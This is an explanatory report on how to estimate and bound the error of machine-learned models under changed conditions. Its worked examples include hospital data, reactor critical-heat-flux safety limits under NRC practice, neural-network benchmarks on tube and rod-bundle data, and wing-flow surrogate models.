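# Quantifying the error of machine learning models when test conditions change

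## What it means to measure a model's error when conditions change

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data. A developer chooses a general form, such as a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and an algorithm sets those numbers so that the outputs agree with a collection of worked examples. The resulting function f takes an input x (a chest X-ray, a pressure and a flow rate, a question in English) and returns a prediction f(x) of the correct answer y. Nobody derives f from first principles, so the usual way to judge it is to test it on examples that were not used to fit it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division of the data into training and test parts the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

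Scoring a model requires a loss, a rule L(y, f(x)) that assigns a penalty to the prediction f(x) when the correct answer is y. For a classifier, the loss is commonly 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. For a model that predicts a quantity, the squared difference between y and f(x) is common. Developers usually publish the average loss over the test set.

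A model's test error describes the place the test set came from. A model tested at one hospital may be used at another, with older patients and a different scanner. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists special difficulties of AI models, including that their performance can change over time or from one deployment environment to another.

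### Error as a function of the condition

Call any setting in which people test or use the model a condition, c: a hospital, a camera, a range of pressures, a prompt format. Each condition has its own distribution of inputs and answers, P_c, and the model has its own error there:

R(c) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ], where the pair (X, Y) comes from P_c.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) defines the same expectation over the distribution met in deployment, and adds that a test estimates it only when the held-out data reasonably represent that distribution. A model can therefore have a different error under each condition, and its error is a single number only once someone specifies a condition or a way of combining conditions. People want at least four ways of doing this in practice.

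- The average over conditions, E[R(C)], where C varies over the population of conditions in which the model will work. This suits an owner of hundreds of sites who absorbs the good and the bad together.
- A high percentile, such as the level that R(C) stays below in 95 percent of conditions. A limit that covers a stated share of a population with a stated confidence is a tolerance limit, a standard tool in reactor safety.
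- The worst condition, the maximum of R(c) over some set. The set has to come first, because with no restriction one can always imagine a camera with its lens cap on.
- The next unseen condition, R(C_new). This is what a single hospital about to install the model wants to know. It is a random quantity, and a range that should contain it is a prediction interval, which is wider than a confidence interval for the average.

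Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) gives the example of a component under load, where the maximum stress may be far more uncertain than the average stress, so a single statement of uncertainty cannot describe both.

### Bias in the model, bias in the test, and luck

Error rates ignore direction. Model bias keeps it: b(c) = E[f(X) − Y], the average of predicted minus true value within condition c. A bathroom scale that reads one kilogram heavy still reads one kilogram heavy after a thousand weighings. More measurements pin the bias down more precisely and do nothing to reduce it. With squared loss, bias is one of two parts of the error:

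R(c) = b(c)² + the variance of f(X) − Y within c.

Biases of opposite sign cancel when someone averages over conditions. A temperature model that runs two degrees high all winter and two degrees low all summer has no bias over the year, and is two degrees out on a typical day. The same happens inside a yes-or-no classifier, where a missed case offsets a false alarm, so that zero bias is compatible with a large error rate. A bias that somebody has measured is at least useful. The National Research Council notes that an engineer can simply raise predictions that run systematically 10 percent low. The correction is only as good as the assumption that the bias is the same in the next condition. (Statistics textbooks also use "bias" for the average miss of a learning method over many imaginary retrainings. Here the model is fixed and already trained.)

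Estimation bias is a property of the test procedure. Baygin and colleagues define it as the expected value of the reported error minus the true error in the intended use, so a negative value means the test is optimistic. A test is optimistic when developers pick the best of many models using the same data on which they report its error. It can be pessimistic when they test a model fitted on half the data but will fit the final one on all of it. A subtler cause of bias is using the wrong unit to count the sample. Suppose a dataset has 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30, and if stretches from one person land in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by picking up signals peculiar to that person. Repeating the split a hundred times then gives a stable estimate of the error on people already in the training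 data, which is an easier task. Testing a model at hospital A for use at hospital B also produces estimation bias, equal to the difference in true error between the two hospitals, R(A) − R(B), even if the work at A was flawless.

The remaining error is random and depends on which items happened to end up in the test set. If the true error rate is θ and the test has n independent items, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution. The measured error rate therefore has a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/n), as Hsu (2023) explains in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*. For a 5 percent error rate, this is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 items and 0.07 with 100,000. Adding items changes neither kind of bias, so a very large test set can give a precise but wrong estimate.

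### Three ways the data can shift

The source is the data with known correct answers, and the target is the setting where we want to know the model's error. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. The most common way to classify shifts is based on the two ways of factoring a joint distribution: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. If r(x) is the model's expected loss at input x, the target error is the average of r(x) under the new p(x). The tester can estimate it by giving more weight to source items that are more common in the target than in the source. *Probabilistic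 Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) does this for existing test cases that do not follow the mix of situations expected in use, sorting them into classes and reweighting each class by its modelled probability. Reweighting does not help for kinds of input that are missing from the source.

Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. For example, flu looks the same in July and January, but far more patients have it in January. Suppose a flu detector misses 10 percent of flu cases and raises a false alarm for 2 percent of patients without flu. The change in prevalence alone raises its error rate from 2.4 percent when 5 percent of patients have flu to 5.2 percent when 40 percent do.

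Concept shift changes p(y | x). For example, if a house with the same rooms on the same street sells for more than it did five years ago, a model that predicted its price correctly then will predict too low a price now. Reweighting the old sales cannot correct this error. Detecting the change requires at least some new sale prices, because the houses' features are the same as before.

Real changes usually involve more than one type of shift. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate and label shift are popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute, but critics have found that neither is sufficient alone for common tasks. The paper studies a type of shift that combines the two. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) is part of a line of theory that tries to bound the target error by the source error plus a measure of the shift. It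 allows the correct answer to vary at a given x, so it can account for noisy labels and unrecorded causes that older theories left out. All such bounds are difficult to apply in practice because the concept part of the shift depends on target answers, which are usually unavailable.

### An upper bound when the test matches the use

An upper bound is a value that the error stays below with a stated confidence, under stated assumptions. The simplest case has no shift at all. Let the test contain n items, drawn independently from the very distribution the model will meet, and let the model get k of them wrong. For any candidate error rate p, the binomial formula gives the probability of seeing k or fewer mistakes:

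P(at most k | p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k.

The probability of seeing so few mistakes on the test falls as the true error rate p rises. The bound is the largest p for which this probability is still at least δ, with δ = 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. If the true error rate were higher than the bound, less than 5 percent of tests would produce so few mistakes. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves that the bound holds for every classifier and every distribution, and calls it essentially perfectly tight.

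Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on how far averages of bounded quantities stray from their expectation, gives a looser version that needs only a pocket calculator:

R ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 50 mistakes in 1,000 items, the exact method gives an upper bound of 6.3 percent on the error rate, and Hoeffding's bound gives 8.9 percent. The gap matters most for models with low error. At an observed error of 38 in 100, Langford gets two-sided 90 percent intervals of 30 to 47 percent with the exact method and 26 to 50 percent with Hoeffding's bound, a difference many people could accept.

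When the test produces no failures in n trials, the sum reduces to one term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this term equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper 95 percent bound on the failure rate just under ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. For example, showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure, while showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

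Reporting error as the mean plus or minus two standard deviations fails when a model makes no errors on the test set. The standard deviation is then zero and the interval has no width, even though no finite test can establish the error rate exactly. Langford trained decision trees on a series of public data sets and found this problem with perfect test scores. Some of the other two-sigma intervals extended below 0 or above 1.

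The exact bound, Hoeffding's version and the rule of three all require test items drawn independently from the same distribution as the data in use, and a model that the developer fixed before seeing those items. Langford calls independent draws the "only unverifiable assumption" in his framework, and his own example doesn't fully satisfy it, since today's weather resembles yesterday's. Recent refinements keep the assumption. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which also assumes that inputs arrive independently from one distribution, bounds the chance that the next input triggers a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound holds simultaneously at every point in the test, so testers may stop as soon as it drops below their threshold.

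### Ten conditions

Suppose a team tests a classifier in ten conditions, say ten hospitals, with 1,000 items in each. The error is 3 percent in nine of them and 23 percent in the tenth. The pooled error over all 10,000 items is 500/10,000, or 5 percent. An upper limit on the error depends on what the team wants it to cover.

| What the limit should cover | Calculation, in percent | Upper 95 percent limit |
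|---|---|---|
| New items from these ten hospitals in equal shares | 5 + 1.645 × 0.218 | about 5.4 |
| The average over all hospitals of this kind | 5 + 1.833 × 6.32/√10 | about 8.7 |
| One new hospital | 5 + 1.833 × 6.32 × √(1 + 1/10) | about 17 |

The first row treats the items as 10,000 independent draws, which gives their average a standard deviation of 0.218 points. This naive bound is correct for the narrow question beside it. If the bad hospital supplied half of the cases instead of a tenth, the error would be 13 percent.

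For the other two rows, the sampled units are the ten hospitals. Their error rates have a standard deviation of 6.32 points, far more than chance variation within a hospital could produce (about half a point at a 3 percent error rate). The factor 1.833 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for having estimated that spread from only ten values. Items from one hospital share its scanners, staff and patients, so after the first few hundred, further items add little information about hospitals in general. For estimating error across hospitals, the 10,000 items provide about as much information as 119 independent ones. With 100,000 items per hospital, the first limit would fall to 5.04 percent and the others would hardly change. Only more hospitals would help, which agrees with the warning from Baygin and colleagues that leaving out one site at a time addresses the right question but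 is very uncertain when there are few sites.

The limit in the third row looks wrong, since one of the ten hospitals already exceeds it by six points. This can happen partly because a 95 percent limit is not a maximum. Even under ideal assumptions, one new hospital in twenty would lie above it. The more important reason is that the formula assumes error rates across hospitals follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, and these plainly do not, since nine are close together and one is far away. The same formula gives a lower limit of minus 7 percent, which is impossible for an error rate.

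The limit fails because of how the standard deviation is calculated. When nine of ten values are equal and the tenth is higher, the tenth always lies 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to its distance from the others. The limit always lies 1.92 standard deviations above the mean, so the tenth value always exceeds it. If the tenth hospital had shown an error of 93 percent, the limit would have been 67 percent.

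A team can use ranks instead of assuming a normal curve. If the next hospital comes from the same population as the first ten, it has at most one chance in eleven of being the worst of the eleven. So 23 percent is an upper limit for the next hospital with 91 percent confidence, and reaching 95 percent confidence this way takes nineteen hospitals. This method doesn't limit how bad the error could be if the next hospital is the exception. The 8.7 percent limit for the average also assumes a normal curve. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about shape, gives 44 percent for ten hospitals, which is valid but too loose to be of much use. There is plenty of data on the worst of the ten hospitals tested, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 28 percent for its error. That calculation divides the 5 percent risk among the ten hospitals because the team picked the worst after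 seeing the results, and the limit applies only to those ten.

Every figure for hospitals beyond the ten also depends on the ten being roughly a random sample, and hospitals that volunteer for a trial may not be. The team would do better to publish the 23 percent alongside any limit, and to find out what is different about the hospital it came from.

### Verification, validation and context of use

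Engineers who simulate bridges, rockets and reactors distinguish verification from validation. The National Research Council defines verification as determining how accurately a computer program solves the equations of the mathematical model, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, asks whether the programmers implemented the model correctly and whether the model matches reality. The second question matters more for a learned model. A computer can carry out a neural network's arithmetic perfectly and still give a wrong answer, since the network need not correspond to any accepted equation. Machine learning practitioners often call the data they use for tuning a "validation set". The FDA avoids that usage, and in this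 report validation always means checking a model against reality on data kept for that purpose.

A model's context of use is its specific role and scope in answering a question. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose and which must be monitored for a life-threatening reaction. In the other, a model checks the fill level of drug vials, and staff also measure a sample from every batch. A wrong decision is serious in both, but the FDA rates the first use as high risk and the second as medium because the staff's measurements provide an independent check. An R(c) that is acceptable for the vials could therefore be unacceptable for the patients.

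These ideas came to AI from physics-based modelling. The FDA's earlier guidance, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), explicitly excluded machine learning models. The 2025 draft takes its concepts of context of use and model risk from a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for physics-based models of medical devices.

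The terms used to validate simulations carry over to machine learning more easily than the grounds for trusting a model in new conditions. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a domain of validation, the region of inputs in which a model's outputs compare well with the reference data, and notes that people can run a model outside it. The application domain, the range in which the model's owners permit its use, may or may not lie inside the domain of validation. The boundary of the domain of validation is also hard to draw. The National Research Council gives the example of a model of falling balls, checked with a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 metres, then used to predict the fall time of a softball from 100 metres. The softball's size and density lie between those of the tested balls, but its surface is different and no ball was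 tested from that height. The council considered it an open question how far to widen the uncertainty for such a case, even though its model included gravity and air resistance, and many machine learning models have no such physics built in.

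## One error limit for reactor boiling models across operating conditions

Engineers who license nuclear reactors also depend on models with little built-in physics to support predictions beyond the tested conditions. These models predict when boiling water will stop cooling the fuel properly. Physical reasoning suggests the form of their equations, but engineers fit the coefficients to experimental data, as in machine learning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed such models since its founding in 1975, and for most US reactors it uses a model's error to set a single safety limit.

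### Critical heat flux

In a reactor, water flows past hot fuel rods, and boiling at their surface carries heat away efficiently. If the heat flux (the power passing through each square metre of surface) rises above a limit called the critical heat flux, this cooling suddenly becomes much worse. In a pressurised-water reactor, bubbles can no longer remove heat fast enough and vapour begins to cover the rod. In a boiling-water reactor, the thin film of water on the rod dries out. The rod keeps producing the same power, so its surface gets hotter and may weaken or melt.

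The critical heat flux depends on the pressure, the flow rate, the share of vapour in the water and the shape of the channel. In *Critical heat flux (CHF) for water flow in tubes* (2000), Hall and Mudawar found more than 100 formulas for one simple case, water below its boiling point in an evenly heated round tube. They took this as a sign that the phenomenon was poorly understood. In their view, the only reliable way to assess a formula is to compare it with experimental data.

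NRC staff reach a similar conclusion. Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, advise engineers to treat these models as data-driven, even where physics informed the equations, and to keep them within the range of their validation data. The framework draws on 40 years of NRC reviews. The NRC published the work of Kaizer and colleagues in March 2019 as a draft for public comment, and its web page still described it as a draft in March 2021. (A subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers is working on a counterpart for machine learning, according to *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*.)

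For pressurised-water reactors, the usual measure of safety margin is the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, or DNBR:

DNBR = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux at the same place.

If the model were perfect, any departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) above 1 would be safe. Because models have errors, the operator must keep the DNBR above a somewhat higher limit. This limit must give at least a 95 percent probability, with 95 percent confidence, that the hottest rod keeps its cooling during normal operation and foreseeable disturbances.

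### Measuring the error in use

Calculating a model's error requires deciding which predictions to compare with each measurement. Kaizer and colleagues give the example of a test bundle with 25 rods. A computer code divides the water around the rods into 36 channels and each channel into 48 heights, and the model predicts a critical heat flux at all 1,728 places. The experimenters raise the power until a temperature sensor's reading jumps, typically by 11 to 28 °C in under a second. Several sensors often show a jump at about the same time, and an inner rod borders four channels, so the experiment yields one measured value and perhaps 20 predictions to compare it with.

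Their solution is to copy the safety analysis. An analyst studying a real reactor doesn't know where cooling will fail, and looks for the place with the lowest DNBR. The validation should use the prediction at that place too, even if cooling failed somewhere else in the experiment. Each test then gives one ratio:

r = measured critical heat flux / predicted critical heat flux.

A ratio below 1 is non-conservative, because cooling failed at a lower heat flux than the model predicted. The ratios from all the tests make up the validation error. Kaizer and colleagues treat them as a sample from a larger population, the ratios engineers would get if they could test every condition in which they might use the model for a plant. The safety limit depends on the assumption that the sample represents this population.

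Testing a model on its own training data violates that assumption. They estimate that this can shift the uncertainty by 2 to 3 percent, even for a well-built model. NRC staff have mostly accepted models whose developers set aside 20 or 30 percent of the data for validation.

### Where the tests are

The sample also has to cover the conditions in which the model will be used. Developers normally define this application domain by setting a minimum and a maximum for each input, such as pressure and flow rate. The domain is therefore a box with one dimension for each input, often six or more. The expected domain, which contains the conditions that will actually occur in a plant, is smaller and has an irregular shape that one engineer called a "hyper-jelly bean". Kaizer and colleagues distinguish six kinds of region.

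| Region | Where the tests are | Use of the model there |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Inside it and all around it | Justified |
| Local hole | All around it, with few or none inside | Generally acceptable if the hole is small |
| Edge | On some sides only | Reasonable near the data; needs other support farther out |
| Isolated, behaviour known | Far away | Acceptable if there are other grounds, such as predictions that are certainly too low |
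| Isolated, behaviour unknown | Far away | Unsafe, though the code gives no warning |
| Outside the box | Not applicable | The code reports an error |

The fifth kind results from using a box. If the tests filled a ball that just touched the sides of the box, the ball would take up 79 percent of the box in two dimensions but only 8 percent in six. Most of a six-dimensional box can therefore be empty even though the tests span the full range of every input.

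Checking one input at a time won't reveal which combinations of inputs were never tested. If all the low-pressure tests used low flow and all the high-pressure tests used high flow, both ranges look complete even though no test combined low pressure with high flow. NRC staff usually ask for plots of every pair of inputs, which makes 15 plots for six inputs. Kaizer and colleagues knew of no method that considers all the inputs together and no numerical standard for how dense the tests should be. Reviewers compare the density with that of the tests used for models the NRC approved earlier.

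### Two ways to calculate a 95/95 limit

If the true ratio at some condition is r, cooling fails there when the DNBR falls to 1/r. The analyst therefore needs a 95/95 tolerance limit, which is a value that 95 percent of the ratios exceed, with 95 percent confidence. The confidence level is needed because the limit is estimated from a finite number of tests.

Owen's method assumes that the ratios follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Five percent of them then lie below μ − 1.645σ. From n tests the analyst has only a sample mean m and a sample standard deviation s, and looks for a factor k that satisfies

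P( m − k·s ≤ μ − 1.645σ ) = 0.95.

Rearranging the inequality inside the brackets gives

[ √n(m − μ)/σ + 1.645√n ] / (s/σ) ≤ k√n.

The left-hand side follows a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√n. This distribution does not depend on μ or σ, so k is its 95th percentile divided by √n. Owen published tables of k in 1963. The factor is 2.13 for 40 tests and 1.84 for 200, and it approaches 1.645 as the number of tests grows. The DNBR limit is 1/(m − k·s), usually rounded up.

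Suppose 200 tests give ratios with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The tolerance limit is 1.00 − 1.837 × 0.06 = 0.890. The safety limit is its reciprocal, 1.124, which rounds up to 1.13.

Wilks's method does not assume that the ratios are normally distributed. It takes the lowest of the n ratios as the limit. This limit is too high only if every ratio lies above the true fifth percentile, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 0.051 for 58 tests and 0.048 for 59, so 59 is the smallest number of tests that gives 95 percent confidence.

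With more tests, the analyst can discard some of the lowest ratios. For 200 tests, the limit is the fifth-lowest ratio. If the data were normal, this ratio would typically be about 0.88 and the safety limit about 1.14. Owen's method, which assumes normality, would give 1.12, so dropping the assumption would raise the safety limit only slightly. With 40 tests, even using the lowest ratio as the limit gives only 87 percent confidence.

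Both methods require independent ratios from a single population. Wilks's method works for a population with any distribution, but it doesn't account for error that changes at high pressure.

### When the tests come from different populations

Suppose 40 of the 200 tests used a different axial power shape, meaning that the heating varied differently along the rods. Suppose also that the ratios from these 40 tests have a mean of 0.95 and the same standard deviation of 0.06. Owen's method gives 0.95 − 2.126 × 0.06 = 0.822 for this subset, and a safety limit of about 1.22. Most of the increase comes from the lower mean, which alone would raise the limit to 1.19. The rest comes from having only 40 tests.

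If a plant ran with this power shape exactly at the pooled limit of 1.124, cooling would fail in about 16 percent of cases instead of 5 percent. A limit of 1.22 everywhere would solve the problem, but the plant would have to run with about 8 percent less heat flux at its hottest point, even in conditions where the model is accurate.

Kaizer and colleagues advise analysts to test whether data sets are poolable, meaning that they could have come from one population. Standard tests compare means (the t-test and analysis of variance), spreads (the F-test) and the shape of the distribution. For pressurised-water reactors, analysts should at least separate the data by axial power shape and by whether the channel borders a guide tube, because these sets have not been poolable in the past. If the sets differ, the limit should come from the worst one. In the example, a t-test would easily detect the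 difference, because the mean of the 40 tests is six standard errors below the mean of the other 160.

Anyone who runs 14 of these tests at the 5 percent level has more than an even chance of finding a difference that isn't there, and Kaizer and colleagues advise using them only when necessary. The tests can also miss real differences when subsets are small. If ten data points came from a condition with a true mean of 0.97 instead of 1.00, a t-test would miss the difference about two times in three.

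Kaizer and colleagues report a more basic objection, which Piepel and Cuta raised in 1993. Piepel and Cuta argued that the errors of such a model probably come from many populations, because its accuracy varies across the domain, so there would be no single fifth percentile to estimate. Kaizer and colleagues agree that this is likely, but they consider it reasonable to treat the errors as one population if the errors look consistent and the data contain no obvious non-conservative subregion, meaning a part of the domain where the model predicts too high by more than the limit allows for. This approach is practical, but it depends heavily on how well analysts can find such a subregion.

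For a long time the usual method was to plot the ratio against each input and look for a trend. Kaizer (2015) tested this method by deliberately putting a non-conservative subregion into a critical heat flux model, and the usual checks did not find it. If a model is wrong only at low pressure combined with high flow, for example, a plot against pressure mixes the bad points with many good ones at the same pressure.

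Kaizer's own method did find the planted subregion. The analyst looks at up to three inputs at a time, picks a suspicious cluster by eye, and then tests whether chance could explain it. Choosing a cluster because it looks bad and then testing it on the same data exaggerates the evidence against it, though this mistake makes the limit too strict. In recent NRC reviews, the method has found several non-conservative subregions that needed more analysis or testing, so some models that passed the older checks did have the problem Piepel and Cuta described.

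What to do about a bad subregion is also in dispute. Pivovar and Wieckhorst (2019), in *Quantile Regressions Applied to Pressurized Water Reactor CHF Correlation Safety Criteria*, call it overly conservative to base the whole limit on the subregion with the largest spread. They propose a limit that varies smoothly with the operating condition x. Quantile regression fits a curve q(x) by minimising the sum of a lopsided penalty over all the tests:

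penalty = 0.05 × (r − q(x)) if r is above the curve, and 0.95 × (q(x) − r) if r is below it.

A point below the curve is penalized 19 times as much as one equally far above it, so the best curve has about 5 percent of the points below it. The safety limit at x is 1/q(x). In the example, the limit could be 1.22 for the difficult power shape and lower elsewhere.

This gives up less power than a single worst-case limit and uses all the data. However, the fitted curve only estimates the fifth percentile, and a 95/95 claim must also allow for the error in that estimate. Only about two of the 40 tests in the subset should fall below the curve, so its height there depends largely on tests at neighbouring conditions and on the assumption that the error changes smoothly.

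### Neural networks on the tube data

The Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a benchmark that gives machine learning researchers a shared set of critical heat flux data, based on an NRC database. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (Iskhakov, 2025) lists four tasks in the benchmark's first phase: choosing the inputs, building models, evaluating them and their uncertainty, and a blind test on data the organisers had withheld. The blind test keeps developers from tuning their models to the answers, but it tests a new condition only if the withheld experiments include one. The second phase will add more complicated geometries and heating patterns.

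The database contains 24,579 measurements from 60 sources, all for water in evenly heated tubes. It also contains a trap, which Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, explain. One of the recorded quantities is the outlet quality, roughly the share of vapour in the water leaving the tube. By conservation of energy,

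h_out = h_in + 4qL/(GD),

where h is the energy per kilogram of water, q the heat flux, L and D the tube's length and diameter, and G the flow rate per unit area. The experimenters recorded each point as cooling failed, so q is the critical heat flux itself. A network that receives both the inlet temperature and the outlet quality can solve this equation for q without learning anything about boiling. Cazzola and colleagues therefore left out the inlet temperature.

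They also removed unreliable data, which left 22,872 points, and trained a neural network on 80 percent of them. On a separate 10 percent of the points, the network's root-mean-square error was 10.1 percent of the measured value. They report an error of 36 percent for the standard look-up table on the benchmark data, even though Groeneveld and colleagues had used this database to build the table.

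A statistical test showed that the size of the network's errors depended on the inputs, which is the objection Piepel and Cuta had raised about an earlier kind of model. Cazzola and colleagues then compared several ways of putting an interval around each prediction, aiming for 95 percent coverage, meaning that 95 percent of the measured values should fall inside their intervals.

Conformal prediction adds an error margin to a model that is already trained. The margin here was 302 kilowatts per square metre on either side of every prediction, roughly the 95th percentile of the model's absolute errors on 300 points set aside for this purpose. An adaptive version trains a second network to estimate the size of the error at each input and scales the margin accordingly.

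Two other methods make the interval part of the training. In heteroscedastic regression, the network predicts both a value and a standard deviation, and large errors cost less where it has predicted a large standard deviation. In the quality-driven method, the network predicts a value, a lower bound and an upper bound. Its loss combines the prediction error, the average width of the intervals that contain the measured value, and a penalty proportional to

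max(0, 0.95 − coverage)².

The penalty disappears once coverage reaches 95 percent, and from then on the network can improve only by narrowing the intervals or predicting better.

| Method | Average margin, percent of prediction | Coverage on test data, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant margin | 31.4 | 93.1 |
| Conformal, adaptive margin | 22.8 | 96.9 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 20.8 | 97.2 |
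| Quality-driven | 19.2 below, 28.7 above | 96.0 |

Margins that vary with the condition are clearly better on these data, since three of the four methods gave narrower intervals with higher coverage. The variation also makes physical sense, because relative uncertainty was greatest at outlet qualities between 0.25 and 0.5, where one mechanism of cooling failure gives way to another. Some adaptive margins in that range exceeded 100 percent of the prediction, which a single average would have hidden.

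Cazzola and colleagues attribute the constant margin's 93.1 percent coverage to its inability to adapt, but chance is enough to explain the shortfall. Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage even when errors are uneven. With only 300 calibration points, however, coverage varies by about 1.3 percentage points from one calibration set to another, and about half of all such sets would give less than 95 percent. A 95/95 limit has to allow for this variation, so Wilks's method would use the ninth-largest of the 300 errors as the margin, whereas conformal prediction uses the fifteenth-largest.

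Heteroscedastic regression models were kept only if they reached 95 percent coverage at evaluation, so their high coverage is partly a result of selection. One variant's few misses were mostly at low predicted heat fluxes, which suggests its margins were too narrow there and too wide elsewhere. A quality-driven variant produced upper bounds below its own prediction for 598 points.

The most serious limitation is that the training and test sets draw on the same sources in the same proportions, so nearly every laboratory and test rig in the test data also appears in the training data. The results therefore apply to further measurements from those rigs. Estimating the error on a new rig would require testing on whole sources left out of training.

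### From tubes to rod bundles

Reactors contain bundles of rods, where water crosses between channels and spacers disturb the flow. In *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026) tested how well models trained only on tubes perform on rod bundles. One model was a neural network alone, and two were hybrids in which a network learns to correct the errors of an older method, either the look-up table or the Bowring formula.

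Their choice of inputs shows how misleading a test in the training condition can be. Their earlier model used inlet conditions and had an average error of 2.9 percent on tubes. Using inlet conditions assumes an isolated channel, but the channels in a rod bundle are not isolated. For the bundle they used only local conditions, which raised the average error on tubes to about 12 percent. They expected the earlier model to do badly in a reactor, despite its lower error on tubes.

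The bundle data consisted of eight tests on a set of 25 rods. A positive error here means that the prediction was too high.

| Model | Average error, percent | Average size of error, percent | Range, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | −21.3 | 21.3 | −28.1 to −13.5 |
| Neural network alone | −14.8 | 14.8 | −18.1 to −12.2 |
| Look-up table with network correction | +1.3 | 6.4 | −14.8 to +13.5 |

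Furlong and colleagues rate the hybrid the most accurate model and report the 1.3 percent as its mean error. That figure is low because errors in opposite directions cancel. The average size of the hybrid's errors is 6.4 percent, which is still the smallest of the six models compared. But the hybrid predicted too high in six of the eight tests, which they note is undesirable for safety, while the network alone always predicted too low.

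A safety limit would reverse the ranking, because a tolerance limit corrects for a consistent bias, and the network alone has a large bias but a small spread. With the errors converted to measured-to-predicted ratios and Owen's factor of 3.19 for eight tests, the DNBR limit is about 0.93 for the network alone and 1.40 for the hybrid. At these limits, a plant could typically reach 92 percent of the true critical heat flux with the network alone and 72 percent with the hybrid. The calculation is only an illustration, because all eight tests used nearly the same bundle and cooling always failed on the same rod. For a claim about new bundle designs, the tests count as little more than one observation.

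The bundle results also depend on the flow simulation that supplies the model's inputs. One setting, which controls how strongly water mixes between channels, can change the predicted critical heat flux by more than 50 percent. Furlong and colleagues used a value that an earlier study had optimised for this same set of tests, so the errors may be larger for bundles without a tuned value. Because of this sensitivity, Kaizer and colleagues want the validation and the safety analysis to use the same code and settings. If engineers change either, they can still use the existing experiments, but they have to recalculate every ratio and derive the limit again.

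## Estimating the bias of learned flow-simulation surrogates

The rod-bundle tests used a flow simulation to supply a learned model's inputs, but in aircraft design the learned model often replaces the simulation. A program that solves the equations of fluid motion on a grid of small cells can take hours for one wing at one speed, and a designer may want results for thousands of combinations of wing shape and speed. The replacement, called a surrogate, is a fast model that developers fit to a limited number of simulation results.

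Let f(x) be the surrogate's prediction at condition x, S(x) the simulator's result and y(x) the true value. The surrogate's error has two parts:

f(x) − y(x) = [f(x) − S(x)] + [S(x) − y(x)].

Developers can measure the surrogate's error against the simulator, f(x) − S(x), at any condition x by running the simulator again. Measuring the simulator's error against reality, S(x) − y(x), requires an experiment. Each error can be positive or negative, so the two can add up or cancel.

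### A learned model of a wing

*Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2024) measures both errors for a symmetric wing section that NASA uses as a standard test of flow simulations. A neural network predicts the lift and drag coefficients, which are the forces on the wing scaled to remove the effects of its size and of the air's speed and density. Its inputs are the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the Reynolds number, which compares the speed of the flow and the size of the wing with the viscosity of the air. The network was trained on simulations at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million and angles from −10 to 10 degrees.

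On simulations left out of training, the network's root-mean-square error was about 0.0006 for the lift coefficient and 0.0002 for the drag coefficient. The lift coefficient is around 1 at an angle of attack of 10 degrees, so the network reproduced the simulated lift almost perfectly. Its error against wind-tunnel measurements was much larger. It was below 20 percent over most of the range of angles, and higher near zero degrees, where the lift is close to zero. The error on simulations is therefore a far too optimistic estimate of the surrogate's error on real flows.

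The surrogate's error against the wind tunnel measurements closely followed the simulator's error from angle to angle, so most of it came from the simulator. At some angles the surrogate was closer to the measurements than the simulator was, but this was luck. The surrogate had learned only from the simulator, and its small deviations from the simulator's results happened to go in the right direction.

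### The V&V 20 procedure

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard procedure, V&V 20, for comparing a flow simulation with an experiment. Coleman, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, says in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* that it grew out of a US Navy research programme of the late 1990s on whether engineers could rely on flow simulations when designing ships.

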